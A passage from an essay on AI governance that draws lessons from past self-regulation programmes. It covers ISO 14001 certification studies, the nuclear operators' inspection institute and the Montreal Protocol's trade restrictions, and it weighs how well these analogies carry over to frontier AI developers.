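To deal with selection, Potoski and Prakash first estimated how likely each facility was to certify. They then compared how long certified and uncertified facilities spent in violation of the rules, adjusting for hidden characteristics that might have influenced both certification and compliance. The method works best with a factor that affects certification but not compliance. They chose the quantity of emissions because American air rules mostly specify equipment and paperwork rather than how much a plant may emit.

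They found that certification reduced the time a facility spent in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year, with a range of uncertainty from about 1 point to 14. Before adjustment, certified facilities were in violation 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of about four days a year. Most of the effect therefore comes from the adjustment, which implies that certified facilities would have been in violation almost a fifth of the time without the standard. That is plausible for facilities with middling records, but a reader who distrusts the adjustment has only the four-day gap as evidence.

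A facility can obey the rules without polluting less. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), a companion study of more than 3,000 facilities that made a similar effort to deal with selection, found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more than others. But *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu) lists several studies that found no relationship between the standard and environmental performance.

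Location may explain some of the disagreement. *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* compared pollution in 159 countries from 1991 to 2005. More certificates were associated with lower sulphur dioxide emissions in countries with lax environmental rules, but not in countries with strict ones. They were not associated with lower water pollution in either group.

It is unclear why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care. Potoski and Prakash credit ISO 14001's outside audits, which they think discourage members from shirking. But Responsible Care's later experience with certification weakens that explanation. Perhaps the difference is that an auditor can more easily help a plant find violations of existing law than persuade it to exceed the law.

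AI developers, like factories, do most of what matters out of public view, so a trusted certificate could be useful. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that is similar to ISO 14001, has existed since 2023. But AI mostly lacks the detailed law and regular inspection that American factories faced, and Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would have worked without them. The EU comes closest to those conditions, with its code of practice and its power to demand information.

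### The nuclear operators' institute: why nobody stayed out

Every American company that ran a nuclear power plant joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the inspection body the industry created after the Three Mile Island accident. The operators faced several pressures at once.

Nuclear operators shared the consequences of an accident more directly than chemical companies did. Share prices fell across the electricity industry after the Three Mile Island accident, according to research that Barnett and King cite. Regulators then approved no new American reactor until 2012. Federal law also made all reactor operators help compensate the public after a very large accident at any one plant.

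An operator that stayed out would also have lost access to the insurer that the operators jointly own. Insurance is close to a necessity for a company whose plant is worth billions, so few operators could turn down this benefit of membership.

Peer review made membership demanding. The institute's inspection teams include engineers on loan from other operators, who can recognise a badly run control room. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and may find a poor grade in front of their peers harder to bear than a regulator's letter.

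Unlike Responsible Care, the institute had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that could shut a plant. Joseph Rees, who wrote the standard history of the institute, called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute normally keeps its findings private, but by the time King and Lenox wrote, it had twice passed an assessment to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

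The evidence that the institute made plants safer is weaker than the institute's reputation suggests. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that when almost every company joins a programme at the same time, researchers have no non-members to compare them with. American reactors' output rose from under 60% of its maximum in 1980 to nearly 90% in 2000, which suggests much better management. But the commission tightened its rules over the same years, and operators would have learned something from the accident even without the institute.

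Trout compares AI with nuclear power, arguing that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation and that the industry has trouble acting together to prevent one. Trout proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophes, in a way that encourages a few large developers to form a specialised mutual insurer. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the proposal, but concedes that such an insurer is unlikely to appear unless governments intervene.

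Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies and a small chance of a very large accident. The main difference is competition. In 1979 most American electricity companies were regulated local monopolies, so an operator in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to avoid a mistake. AI developers compete for the same customers. They also have no common insurer and, in the United States, no regulator with a clear legal power to shut down an unsafe model. The US government showed that it can improvise such a power when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026, but companies can't easily plan around that.

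### The Montreal Protocol: making it costly to stay out

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined, even though under Barrett's model of environmental treaties, a large group of countries protecting a public good like the ozone layer should achieve little.

Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. When it took effect in January 1989, it had 30 members with about 82% of consumption. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Membership became universal in 2009, with 196 members, and has since risen to 198 as new states joined.

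Members also agreed to stop buying the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop selling to them. The restrictions also covered some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. In an invented example, giving up the chemicals costs a country 3 units, and losing access to all members' markets would cost it 5 units if the rest of the world had joined. If members make up half the market, staying out costs only 2.5 units, so the country prefers to stay out. If they make up two-thirds, staying out costs 3.3 units, so it prefers to join. A treaty that takes effect only when members make up two-thirds of the market therefore spares its first members a period in which outsiders can profit at their expense.

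The Kyoto Protocol had no such trade restrictions, so a country that stayed out kept its markets.

Poorer countries also objected that richer ones had caused most of the damage. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply if they used little of the chemicals. In 1990 members created a fund to pay the poorer countries' additional costs. It started with $160 million for three years, and would grow to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had held out for such help, and both joined within two years, which is good circumstantial evidence that the payments mattered. In the example, if a payment of 1 reduces the cost of joining from 3 to 2, joining becomes worthwhile once members make up 40% of the market.

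Trade limits may have mattered less than this suggests. Rich countries expected to prevent so many skin cancers that some would have gained even by acting alone. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supported international limits on them before the treaty existed and expected to sell the replacements. Nobody can test how many countries would have stayed out without the trade limits.

For AI, the obvious counterpart to the restricted trade is advanced chips, which a few countries control and can refuse to sell. But the United States restricts sales to China regardless of what safety rules China accepts, so the restriction gives China no reason to join a safety agreement. A rule modelled on the Montreal Protocol would offer chips to any country that accepted the safety terms and let others verify its compliance. The United States would have to decide whether it wanted China's agreement more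 than a lead in AI.

AI also has no good equivalent of a tonne of CFCs. Customs officers can weigh a chemical and inspect a refrigerator, but a company can send a model's weights abroad as a computer file.

### The case against reasoning from these programmes

A sceptic could doubt that this history is a good guide to AI, because none of the older programmes asked members to give up a lead over competitors. Chemical companies that reduced their leaks went on selling the same products, nuclear operators kept their customers, and the makers of CFCs had substitutes to sell. A frontier developer that delays a model has no safer substitute that would earn as much. The sceptic would add that the dangers in the older cases were fairly well understood and changed slowly. Chemical companies could take fifteen years to learn that self-assessment was not enough and add auditors, whereas the AI models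 that a pledge was written for may be obsolete before anyone has evaluated the pledge.

This objection is strongest against using Montreal as a guide to slowing AI development. It is much weaker against using the older programmes as a guide to incident reports, outside audits and the exchange of warnings, which don't require a developer to fall behind and closely resemble what chemical companies and nuclear operators did. Even for these measures, the statistical studies describe the average behaviour of hundreds or thousands of companies, while frontier AI has perhaps a dozen important developers. The average matters less when one of them, whether or not it has joined a pledge, could cause the accident.
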